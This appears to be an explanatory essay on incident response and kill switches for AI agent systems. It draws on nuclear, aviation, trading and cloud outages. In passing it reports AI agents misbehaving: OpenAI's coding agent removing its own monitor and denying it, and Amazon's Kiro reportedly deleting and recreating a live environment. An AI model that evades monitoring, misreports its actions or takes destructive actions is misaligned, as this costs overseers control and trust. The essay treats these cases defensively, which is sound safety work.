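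The invoice company can split the decision between a machine and a person. Its trip can immediately block payments to unfamiliar accounts, while the agents keep paying suppliers whose account details match the bank's history. The engineer then has ten minutes to show that the alert is false. If the engineer can't, or doesn't answer the phone, the harness blocks all other payments too. Because the trip has already blocked payments to unfamiliar accounts, a missed alert is likely to delay payments to suppliers rather than empty the company's bank account.

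## Writing steps that work before the cause is known

An engineer with ten minutes to judge an alert needs to know which runbook page to open. An event-based runbook has a procedure for each event, with titles such as "Agents duplicating payments" and "Supplier database hacked", so the engineer has to work out what has happened before choosing one. A symptom-based procedure starts from what the instruments show, such as falling pressure or a rising number of repeated payments, so responders can use it while still looking for the cause.

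An event-based procedure is often better when the diagnosis is right, because its author knew what would need repairing. If the diagnosis is wrong, carefully following the procedure may make things worse. Nuclear power plants relied mainly on event-based procedures until 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread a fairly minor fault and badly damaged a reactor.

### Three Mile Island

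Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Without that water, the steam generators removed less heat from the reactor's cooling water, which grew hotter and rose in pressure. A relief valve opened to let some of the cooling water out, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core. The valve should have closed five seconds after that, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes.

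A light in the control room showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The operators judged how much water the system held from the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. They had been trained not to let the whole system fill with water, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressurizer level was rising, so the operators concluded that the system held too much water. Within about three minutes they had shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

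The reactor was actually running short of water. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure falls, and the cooling water began to boil between five and six minutes into the accident. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there kept rising, so the operators drained off more water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

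Anyone who already believed the valve was shut could explain away each of the other signs of a leak. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's procedures 200°F meant an open valve. But a slight leak had kept the pipe at nearly 200°F for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

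The plant had a procedure for a relief valve that had stuck open, but the operators had no reason to use it. The procedure also left out the fact that water would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with the emergency pumps in September 1977, when their reactor was at only 9% power. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and elsewhere had since recognised the danger, but nobody had told the plants what operators should do.

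A symptom-based step might have been: "Keep the emergency pumps at full flow unless the cooling water is well below its boiling point and its pressure is steady or rising." The operators could have followed this without knowing anything about the valve, because they had the temperature and pressure readings. Since the pressure was falling, the step would have required them to leave the pumps on, whatever the water temperature.

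### Six things to protect

After the accident, the nuclear industry wrote procedures that let a crew protect the core before finding out what was wrong. Seabrook Training Center's *Emergency Response Procedures* (1984), prepared for operators at a plant in New Hampshire, lists six critical safety functions in order of priority:

1. Stop the chain reaction.
2. Cool the core.
3. Keep a heat sink, somewhere for the reactor's heat to go.
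4. Keep the reactor's cooling system intact.
5. Keep the containment building intact.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the cooling system.

Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings that ends in a colour. Green means the function is satisfied, yellow means it may need action, orange means it needs prompt action, and red means it needs immediate action. The crew checks the trees alongside any event-specific procedure it is following. If a tree shows a serious problem, the crew turns to a procedure for restoring that function, whatever the cause.

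At Three Mile Island, the tree for core cooling would have turned yellow once the water began to boil, and orange as steam replaced more of it. The operators worried most about the amount of water in the system, which comes last on the list and whose tree never goes beyond yellow. An operator who finds the pressurizer too full must also check the level in the reactor vessel. The operators at Three Mile Island had no instrument that measured this level directly, so better procedures also required better instruments.

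According to the Seabrook material, restoring these functions is generally not enough to return a plant to normal, so event-specific procedures remain part of the set. The Point Lepreau station in Canada made the same compromise. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, describe one track for recognised causes and another for conditions such as safety readings outside their limits.

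Symptoms can also be ambiguous. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report written after Three Mile Island, raises the concern that very different accidents may share symptoms. A symptom may also be missing when the crew looks for it. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, describes how a steam generator tube broke at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in 1993. The crew reached the step for detecting a broken tube twice, but the radiation monitors were not in alarm either time. The crew's training had discouraged repeating such steps. Eventually the operators recognised the accident for themselves and chose a function-restoration procedure that gave them another chance to diagnose it, and by then the monitors were showing radiation.

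### The form of a step

Even a procedure based on the right readings may be hard to use. In early 1988, NRC staff stopped evaluating whether plants had met their commitments on how to produce the new procedures and concentrated on whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable, according to the agency's *Task HF4*.

Seabrook's guide for procedure writers divides each page into two columns. The left column lists an action and, in capitals, the expected response. The right column lists what to do if that response does not come. For the valve at Three Mile Island, the left column might have been "Check relief valve: CLOSED" and the right "Close the backup valve". Even a tired operator can follow this without deciding what a surprising reading means.

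The expected response has to be evidence that the action worked. The light at Three Mile Island was poor evidence because it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. The flow or temperature in the pipe below the valve would have been better evidence. For the invoice agents, a dashboard showing only that someone has sent the stop command would be as poor as the light.

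Seabrook's writers had to limit each step to one action or a few related ones and specify only readings available in the control room. They also had to state when an operator must finish one task before starting the next, because otherwise the crew may move on while a slow task continues. They put instructions that might apply at any point on the back of the page, where the operator could find them without leaving the current step.

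### Steps to know by heart

Some emergencies leave no time to look up the procedure. If an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots may have a minute or less before lack of oxygen leaves them too impaired to respond. They therefore memorize the first few actions, starting with putting on their oxygen masks, and then use the checklist to confirm those actions and continue. Most of the procedure stays on paper because people under stress forget steps or do them in the wrong order.

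Seabrook similarly let operators perform certain "immediate actions" from memory, and the guide recommended limiting these to checks where possible. An operator who misremembers a check will usually do less harm than one who closes the wrong valve. Yet the guide's example includes 14 immediate actions, which is a lot to remember with alarms going off.

For the invoice company, blocking the agents' payments is probably enough. This works for almost any fault that sends money to the wrong place, and the engineer can undo it. Revoking tokens and cancelling payments require a written list, because the engineer could easily miss a token or a payment.

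### What crews still had to work out

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested for the NRC whether operators who have good steps to follow still need to understand the accident. They used training simulators at two plants, with up to 11 crews from each, and analysed videotapes of 38 simulated emergencies. The crews included operators currently working shifts and staff crews.

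There were two kinds of emergency, and each plant had its own version of both. In one, reactor water leaked into a connected system that removes leftover heat. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply while a relief valve leaked, which is similar to how the Three Mile Island accident began.

The researchers found six kinds of situation in which crews had to think beyond the written steps. At one plant, the procedure required crews to find and isolate a leak but did not explain how. The other plant had a procedure for this type of leak, but crews could not always reach it by following the instructions page by page. Sometimes they had to recognise that they were repeating steps without making progress and find another route. In one version of the water-supply emergency, crews restored the supply and then returned to an earlier procedure with steps that would have cut it off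 again. Most crews realised this and skipped those steps.

In all four versions, the crews had to decide whether the readings came from a fault or from their own actions. Both deliberate cooling and a leak lower the reactor's pressure. Two crews with a leaking valve initially attributed the drop to cooling and decided not to start a safety system.

Crews also had trouble using discretion when the procedure allowed it. A caution let them start a safety system if conditions "degraded", but most did not recognise that the decision was theirs. Most let conditions get worse until they reached a limit with more explicit instructions. A procedure writer who wants responders to use their judgement should therefore make it obvious that the choice is theirs and say what to weigh.

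Most crews performed well, but in every version at least one crew had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues deliberately chose difficult emergencies, so their results show that written steps can fall short with licensed operators and detailed procedures, but not how often this happens in ordinary emergencies. The goal in the Seabrook material had been to cover every conceivable event with a probability above one in 100 million.

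Massaiu reviewed three later studies at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. In one, 14 Swedish crews faced emergencies that included a broken steam generator tube with no radiation reading, modelled on Palo Verde. Nine crews entered the right procedure without meeting its written entry condition. In another study, of five US crews, those that followed the procedures more strictly did worse. Two of the crews had to cool the reactor with emergency injection for 118 and 137 minutes after losing the normal heat sink, and both cooled it too far. The other three needed 57 to 96 minutes.

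That comparison is suggestive, but it involves only five crews, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that following the steps literally would cause problems. Massaiu also notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so strictness may have been partly a result of poor performance.

The remaining study counted every time one of six Swedish crews intentionally did something their current step did not call for. About 60% of these actions benefited the plant. Crews that departed from the steps more often did not perform better or worse overall, but the better crews chose their departures more successfully. Unsuccessful departures came largely from gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents, so permission to improvise is of limited use without that knowledge.

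### Permission to depart from the rules

US law allows for unforeseen situations. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within those conditions that would give adequate or equivalent protection. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The plant must report it to the NRC within an hour.

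Engineers still disagree about how closely crews should follow emergency procedures. Some believe that procedures should cover every contingency and be rewritten whenever a gap is found. Others accept that gaps will remain but think that a crew is more likely to damage the core by improvising than by following an imperfect procedure. Still others argue that a procedure works only if the operators understand its purpose and can adapt it. Massaiu reports that Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, later said that no operator should ever face a situation that an engineer had not already analysed.

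At Three Mile Island, operators using their own judgement overrode a safety system that was working, which is a strong argument for making crews follow procedures strictly. The simulator studies are a strong argument for allowing judgement, since in some accidents crews had no adequate step to follow. The 60% success rate among crews that departed from procedure does not show which approach is better, because nobody knows how the same emergencies would have gone if those crews had followed it.

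The risk of departing from a procedure depends on what the crew does instead. A crew that looks for a leak loses some time if it is wrong, whereas a crew that turns off the emergency cooling may destroy the core. It therefore makes sense to let responders add protection more freely than they remove it. However, starting a safety system unnecessarily can delay recovery, and most of the crews in Roth's study that declined to start one were right.

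The invoice company can adopt the same principle. The duty engineer needs no one's approval to block more payments than the runbook requires, but needs a finance manager's approval to release payments that the runbook would hold.

### Rewriting a page for the invoice agents

Suppose the company's runbook contains this step: "If the agents are duplicating payments, shut them down and reverse the latest software update." Before following it, the engineer has to establish that the agents are responsible. The software that connects them to the bank may be sending each payment request twice, or a supplier may have submitted the same invoices again. Shutting down the agents would not stop the connecting software from resending requests it had already received.

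A symptom-based version begins, "If duplicates exceed 1 in 1,000 payments, follow these steps." The company has to define a duplicate, perhaps as a payment with the same supplier, invoice number and amount as an earlier one. The engineer counts duplicates on the bank's list.

| Action | Expected response | If it does not come |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold every payment that repeats an earlier one | Of two identical £1 test payments, the bank receives only one | Go to step 2; otherwise go to step 3 |
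| 2. Block all the agents' payments | The bank receives no new instructions for one minute | Telephone the bank and ask it to freeze outgoing payments, then go to step 3 |
| 3. Ask the bank to cancel any duplicates it has not yet sent | The bank confirms each cancellation | Ask the bank to recall the payment |

The procedure uses test payments because waiting for another duplicate would take too long. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the agents produce one duplicate every 25 minutes on average, so five minutes without one would be weak evidence that the duplicates have stopped.

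The page starts with a mild step because the threshold is low. Duplicates at this rate cost the company £60 a minute, while blocking all payments would delay £60,000 a minute, nearly all of it owed to honest suppliers. If the connection to the bank is duplicating the payments, the test will fail and the engineer will move on to stronger measures without needing to know why.

A low threshold also produces false alarms. Suppose one payment in 5,000 is a duplicate even when the system is working normally. A batch of 1,000 payments then contains 0.2 duplicates on average, and the probability of finding two or more by chance is about 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2), or 1.75%. Agents that work around the clock process nearly 58 batches a day, so the engineer would open this page unnecessarily about once a day. That is tolerable if the first step holds only repeated payments, but not if it stops all payments.

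The engineer does not need to wait for a batch to finish, since the second duplicate payment crosses the threshold. The second duplicate appears after about five minutes on average if one payment in 100 is a duplicate, and within seconds if the agents pay every invoice twice.

However, the new version could miss a thief who changes suppliers' account numbers, because every payment may go to the wrong account without any duplicates. The company therefore needs something like the reactor's status trees, with a separate limit for each signal its automatic trip can use, such as payments to unfamiliar accounts. While the engineer works on the duplicates, the program that reads the bank's list can check all these signals and direct the engineer to the most urgent problem.

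The old instruction also told the engineer what to repair, and when the latest update was at fault, reversing it was the quickest way to restore payments. The company should keep that instruction on a later page, for use once someone has shown that the update caused the duplicates.

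## Judging whether the system is the cause

A symptom-based page is enough for the engineer's first few minutes, but eventually somebody has to decide whether the agents caused the trouble. The answer determines whether the company should switch them off, leave them alone or use them to help. The security company CrowdStrike sells a kill switch that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, argues that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

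### Three branches

At any moment, responders either suspect the system, have cleared it, or do not know whether it is the cause. If the company with 200 invoice agents finds money going to unfamiliar accounts, its procedure could have a branch for each case.

| | Agents suspected | Agents cleared | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action | Stop the agents and hold all pending payments | Keep the agents running and deal with the real cause | Block payments to unfamiliar accounts, then all payments if ten minutes pass without an answer |
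| Records to trust | The bank's list and anything else the agents cannot write | The agents' log too, unless the real cause could have corrupted it | The bank's list and anything else the agents cannot write |
| Who investigates | People, using tools that do not depend on the agents or their model | People and agents | People, who may follow up leads from the agents but must check them |
| Credentials to cut | All the agents' access tokens | Any that an intruder has used | The agents' permission to edit records or pay new accounts |
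| Whom to tell | The finance director, the security team and the bank, by telephone | Whoever must fix the real cause, and any suppliers it affects | The finance director and the security team, by telephone |

The cause of most incidents is unknown at first. Until it is known, engineers should handle the agents more like suspected agents than cleared ones, because wrongly trusting an agent for ten minutes can lose the company both money and evidence, while wrongly restricting it mostly causes delay. The engineer should remove the agents' permission to edit records before anyone has a firm suspicion, since a faulty agent may overwrite the entries that would reveal the fault.

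The telephone is needed because agents that can read the company's email or chat could read messages about the plan to stop them, and so could an intruder using their tokens. The rule about investigators exists because companies will be tempted to have an AI agent search the logs, which it can do much faster than a person. If that agent runs on the same model as the agents under investigation, it may misread an account number in the same way they did.

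Responders should rule out the agents as the cause only when they have found another cause that explains all the symptoms and independent records show the agents working normally. Tracing an alert to a test the company is running, as OpenAI's responders did two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, is not enough.

### Records that the suspect can write

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agents are at fault, and reads the agents' own log. The log will look normal if the agents are working properly, but it will probably also look normal if they are at fault, because an agent that misreads an account number logs the misread number, and an intruder who controls an agent can log anything. If the log looks normal 90% of the time when the agents are at fault, a normal log lowers the chance that they are at fault only from 50% to 0.45/0.95, or 47%.

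The engineer could instead compare the bank's list of payments with the supplier database, which the agents cannot edit. If the agents are at fault, the account numbers might match in only 5% of cases. A match would therefore reduce the chance that they are at fault to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. A thief may still have altered the database, so the engineer would check it next.

A log entry that points to a fault is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the agents' log shows the same payment going out twice, the engineer should take that seriously, because few faults would produce such an entry by accident. The engineer should be as cautious about an agent's explanation of its own conduct as about a clean log. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, denied removing its own monitor.

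People also leave things out of records, often for honest reasons, as the captain of a Lion Air flight did in October 2018.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, according to the final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

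On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left-hand sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, but the mechanics' test did not reveal the error. Just after the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and it kept shaking for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays also disagreed with the first officer's, which showed that at least one set was wrong but not which one. The captain judged that his own were wrong, handed control to the first officer and confirmed his judgement against a standby instrument.

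The stabiliser then began pushing the nose down without a command from the pilots. After this had happened three times, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which pilots memorise a procedure, and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The movements stopped, but they returned almost immediately when he reconnected the motor a few minutes later. He disconnected it again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

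This was a good diagnostic test. The captain did not know MCAS existed, but he showed that something in the automatic controls was moving the stabiliser, because the fault went away when he disconnected the motor and returned when he reconnected it. He could also end the test in seconds. The invoice company could do something similar by running one agent with a payment limit of £1.

The next crew did not learn of that result. In Jakarta the captain entered three problems in the maintenance log: disagreeing airspeeds, disagreeing altitudes and a warning light. He left out the shaking control column, which he thought those problems had caused, and did not mention the cutout switches. According to FlightGlobal, the inquiry called his decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual". He did write in a separate safety report that the automatic trim (the system that adjusts the stabiliser) was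 running in the wrong direction, but the airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8.30 the next morning, after the aircraft had taken off again at 6.20.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Its pilots had the same shaking column and disagreeing readings. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. The controller said 900 feet, which didn't settle which pilot's display was right, because one showed 790 feet and the other 1,040. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer needed more than a minute to find it. Ten seconds after he started reading it, MCAS began pushing the nose down again. Controllers also gave the crew six changes of heading in less than four minutes.

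The pilots countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. They never identified a runaway stabiliser. The airspeed readings were unreliable, so the checklist they chose was reasonable, but it dealt with a different effect of the same bad sensor. The wing flaps offered a clue, because MCAS worked only when they were retracted. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the repeated movements began after they retracted them again. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the flaps as they retracted, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS had little reason to make the connection.

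On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people. Its crew got further with the diagnosis. After two nose-down movements, the pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. They had apparently identified the right system to disconnect, but disconnecting the motor left the stabiliser in the same dangerous position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before the impact they briefly adjusted the stabiliser electrically, which suggests that they had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

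Boeing had expected pilots to respond better than they did when MCAS activated wrongly. In assessing that danger, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, immediately counter it and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

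Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where it moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the bad sensor that could cause this, so the pilots did not also have to deal with a shaking column and disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The real crews faced all of these at once. On the two fatal flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, the pilots responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

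The NTSB stressed that it was criticising the design assumptions, not analysing the accident pilots' actions. Three flights cannot show exactly how much the extra alerts delayed the diagnosis, because the crews and the sensor errors also differed. A controlled experiment could give some crews the stabiliser fault alone and others the same fault with every alert, then compare how long they took to reach for the cutout switches. Even without that experiment, Boeing's test was clearly too easy, because it removed the competing explanations that make diagnosis difficult. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for cockpit tools that help pilots find the most urgent action, and require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that might accompany a fault.

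### Knight Capital, August 2012

The Lion Air crew did not identify the faulty system. Staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, acted on the right system but changed the wrong part of it.

Knight Capital used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, which broke the function, and did not test it again. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, they switched on Power Peg, and the server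 sent smaller orders to the market without stopping.

From about 8.01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the program and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a very large holding of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which source these trades came from. The main monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports became inaccurate. The technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the program was still trading.

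During the incident, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. They presumably blamed the new code because the trouble had started on its first day of full use, which would have been a good guess in many software incidents. But removing it allowed incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those seven servers too. Over the incident's roughly 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that removing the code made matters worse but did not estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

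Knight's technology staff could have disconnected the program as soon as they reasonably suspected it was at fault, without the accurate diagnosis they needed to repair it. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have stopped the orders, whichever server was at fault. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If staff had to attempt a repair on a live system, they could at least have changed one server first and checked the orders it sent.

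### Cloudflare, November 2025

Responders with a wrong theory can also end up looking for an attacker who does not exist. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019, and some of its staff wrongly suspected an attack at first.

Cloudflare had caused the outage itself. Its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then put duplicate entries into a file used to detect bots (automated visitors) (Cloudflare, 2025). The file grew past a limit in the software that read it, the software failed, and people trying to visit customers' websites saw error pages.

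Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because a database query regenerated the file every five minutes and engineers had updated only some of the database servers, so some versions of the file were good and others bad. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's systems, also went down. That was a coincidence, but some of the team took it to mean that an attacker was targeting both, and a recent series of large attacks made this easier to believe.

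| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11.05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11.28 | Customers' websites begin to show errors |
| 11.32 | Staff start investigating |
| 13.05 | Staff route two services around the failing software, which reduces the damage |
| 13.37 | Staff are confident that the bot-detection file triggered the outage |
| 14.24 | Staff stop the system from creating and distributing new files |
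| 14.30 | Most traffic flows normally again |
| 17.06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare also gives 11.20 as the start of the failures, but with either start time, the team took more than two hours to become confident of the trigger. The suspicion of an attack may explain only part of that delay. According to the timeline, staff spent 11.32 to 13.05 investigating a storage service called Workers KV, which looked like the source of the trouble but was failing because it relied on the software that had crashed.

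The team's most useful early step was to route Workers KV and a login service around the failing software at 13.05, half an hour before anyone was sure the file was the cause. The database change, made 23 minutes before the first errors, was also a clue. The team might have noticed it sooner with a list of recent changes, though a company of Cloudflare's size probably makes so many changes that this one would not have stood out.

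Switching off bot detection during a real attack might have left customers less protected, so the mistaken theory that Cloudflare was under attack was a reason to keep running the component that was causing the outage. Cloudflare has since said it will add more switches for turning off individual features across its whole network.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

People may agree that an AI agent took part in an incident and still disagree about whether it was the cause. GeekWire describes such a dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The *Financial Times* had reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change a system, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

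Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because somebody had misconfigured the permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

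The two explanations of the December outage could both be true. Somebody may have given Kiro too much permission, and Kiro may then have used it badly. Amazon's statement does not address what Kiro reportedly decided to do. If both explanations are right, either tighter permissions or a better decision by Kiro could have prevented the outage, and naming only the excess permissions or only Kiro's decision as the cause is largely a choice about whom to blame.

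Responders can leave that argument until later. During an outage, they need to know whether the agent can still do damage and whether stopping it would help. The cause matters afterwards, when the company decides what to repair, because one explanation suggests narrower permissions and the other suggests requiring approval before agents delete anything. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to its live systems, which seems sensible under either explanation.

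A similar argument followed outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where the document was to be discussed. The *Financial Times* had seen both versions. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reference was deleted to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment.

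Amazon sells AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. A newspaper has some reason to prefer the version in which an AI agent deletes things. The invoice company would have a milder conflict of interest if the manager who bought the agents also decided whether they were at fault. It should give the final judgement to somebody who neither chose nor built them.

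### How sure to be before stopping

In all these cases people had to act before they knew the cause. A simple calculation shows how strong a suspicion has to be to justify a stop. Suppose that stopping the system costs C whether or not it is at fault. Leaving it running costs L if it is at fault, and nothing extra if it is not. If p is the probability that it is at fault, waiting costs pL on average. Stopping is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when

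p > C/L.

Suppose an alert suggests that the invoice agents are sending 5% of payments to the wrong accounts, and the engineer needs 30 minutes to check. The agents make 1,200 payments in that time. If they are at fault, 60 payments of £1,500 go to the wrong accounts, so L is £90,000. Stopping the agents delays all 1,200 payments. If each delay costs £5 in late fees and staff time, C is £6,000. The threshold is 6,000/90,000, or 6.7%.

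The engineer should therefore stop the agents if there is more than about one chance in 15 that they are at fault. Most people would want a much stronger suspicion before suspending a company's payments. A clean log written by the agents left a 47% chance that they were at fault, so the engineer should stop them. Independent records are more useful, since a match between the bank's list and the supplier database left only about a 5% chance, which is low enough to let the agents continue.

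The threshold depends heavily on what share of payments the fault would affect. If 1% of payments were going astray, L would be £18,000 and the threshold 33%. If all of them were, L would be £1.8 million and the threshold 0.33%. The engineer may learn more from quickly estimating how many payments are wrong than from spending several more minutes on the cause.

The threshold also rises if a system that is working properly is helping with the response. Suppose an intruder is submitting false invoices and the agents are rejecting them. If the engineer stops the agents, clerks will take over and pay 40 of the false invoices, at a cost of £60,000. Call this lost benefit B. The company loses it only if the agents were working properly, so stopping now costs C + (1 − p)B on average, while waiting still costs pL. Stopping is cheaper when

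p > (C + B)/(L + B).

With these figures the threshold is 66,000/150,000, or 44%. The engineer now needs close to an even chance that the agents are at fault. Cloudflare's responders would have faced a similar choice if they had thought of switching off bot detection while they still suspected an attack.

This model uses the probability that the agents are at fault, but it should use the probability that a stop would prevent the loss. If a thief has altered the supplier database, the agents are working as designed, but stopping them still saves the money. A stop may also come too late to prevent the whole loss. If half of the bad payments would still reach the thief, stopping saves only £45,000 and the threshold doubles to 13.3%.

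In the model, the decision is also final, although the engineer may learn more within minutes. Suppose a five-minute test can show whether the agents are at fault. If they are, letting them run during the test loses the company £15,000. Whether to stop them first depends on when the company incurs the £6,000 cost of a stop. If the cost builds up steadily at £200 a minute and restarting is free, stopping for the length of the test costs only £1,000 when the agents are working properly, and the threshold stays at 6.7%. If the company incurs the whole £6,000 as soon as it stops them, perhaps because restarting is a long job, the engineer should test first unless the chance of a fault is above 6,000/21,000, or 29%. Weaker evidence of a fault is therefore enough to justify stopping a system that is easy to restart.

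Averages can be misleading when a loss might be ruinous. Knight's losses left it with serious capital problems, and a firm facing that risk should stop sooner than the formula indicates. The company should also count any costs that stopping may impose on other people, such as a small supplier who cannot pay wages until its invoice is paid.

Nobody can judge in an emergency whether the probability is 6% or 8%, so the runbook should give the result in plain words, such as "Stop the agents unless you have good evidence that they are working properly." The company can also make the choice easier by preparing a cheaper stop. For example, blocking only payments to unfamiliar accounts costs £600 instead of £6,000 if it delays a tenth of all payments. If it catches all the bad payments, the threshold falls to 0.67%. The agents can also keep rejecting false invoices while the engineer looks for the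 cause.

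## Emergency access for responders and revocation for the system

An engineer has to log in to stop the invoice agents, and the agents' own access then has to be revoked. But the fault that caused the incident may also have broken the shared login service, and an agent that the company has disabled may still hold an access token that the bank accepts.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost access to the network they needed to repair. The outage lasted almost six hours and also took down WhatsApp and Instagram, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*.

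Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance. A command meant to check the available capacity of the backbone, the network linking the company's data centres, cut every connection on it. Facebook had a tool for catching such commands, but a bug let this one through.

A safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run its part of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If a site cannot reach the data centres, it treats its own connection as faulty and stops advertising itself to the rest of the internet. That is sensible when one site has a problem and others can take over. This time every site lost contact at once and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook's servers, although the DNS servers were still running.

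Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres in the normal way, and their out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main one fails, was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, which are hard to enter and whose equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites news reports that engineers could not get in at all, but Facebook says only that the security procedures took extra time.

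Facebook had practised for losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but never the entire backbone. It concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is a reasonable defence of the locked doors, but a weaker one of the out-of-band network, which failed at the same time as the main network for reasons Facebook does not explain.

### Break-glass accounts

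Login services, like networks, can fail completely. Organisations prepare for this by keeping break-glass accounts, which are highly privileged, closely monitored and reserved for emergencies.

Microsoft's guidance on emergency access accounts for Entra ID, its login service for organisations, describes several ways administrators can lose access. A mobile network failure may block the calls and text messages they need to complete their logins, or the only person with full rights may leave. A company may also require approval to use administrator rights, then have nobody with active rights left to approve the request.

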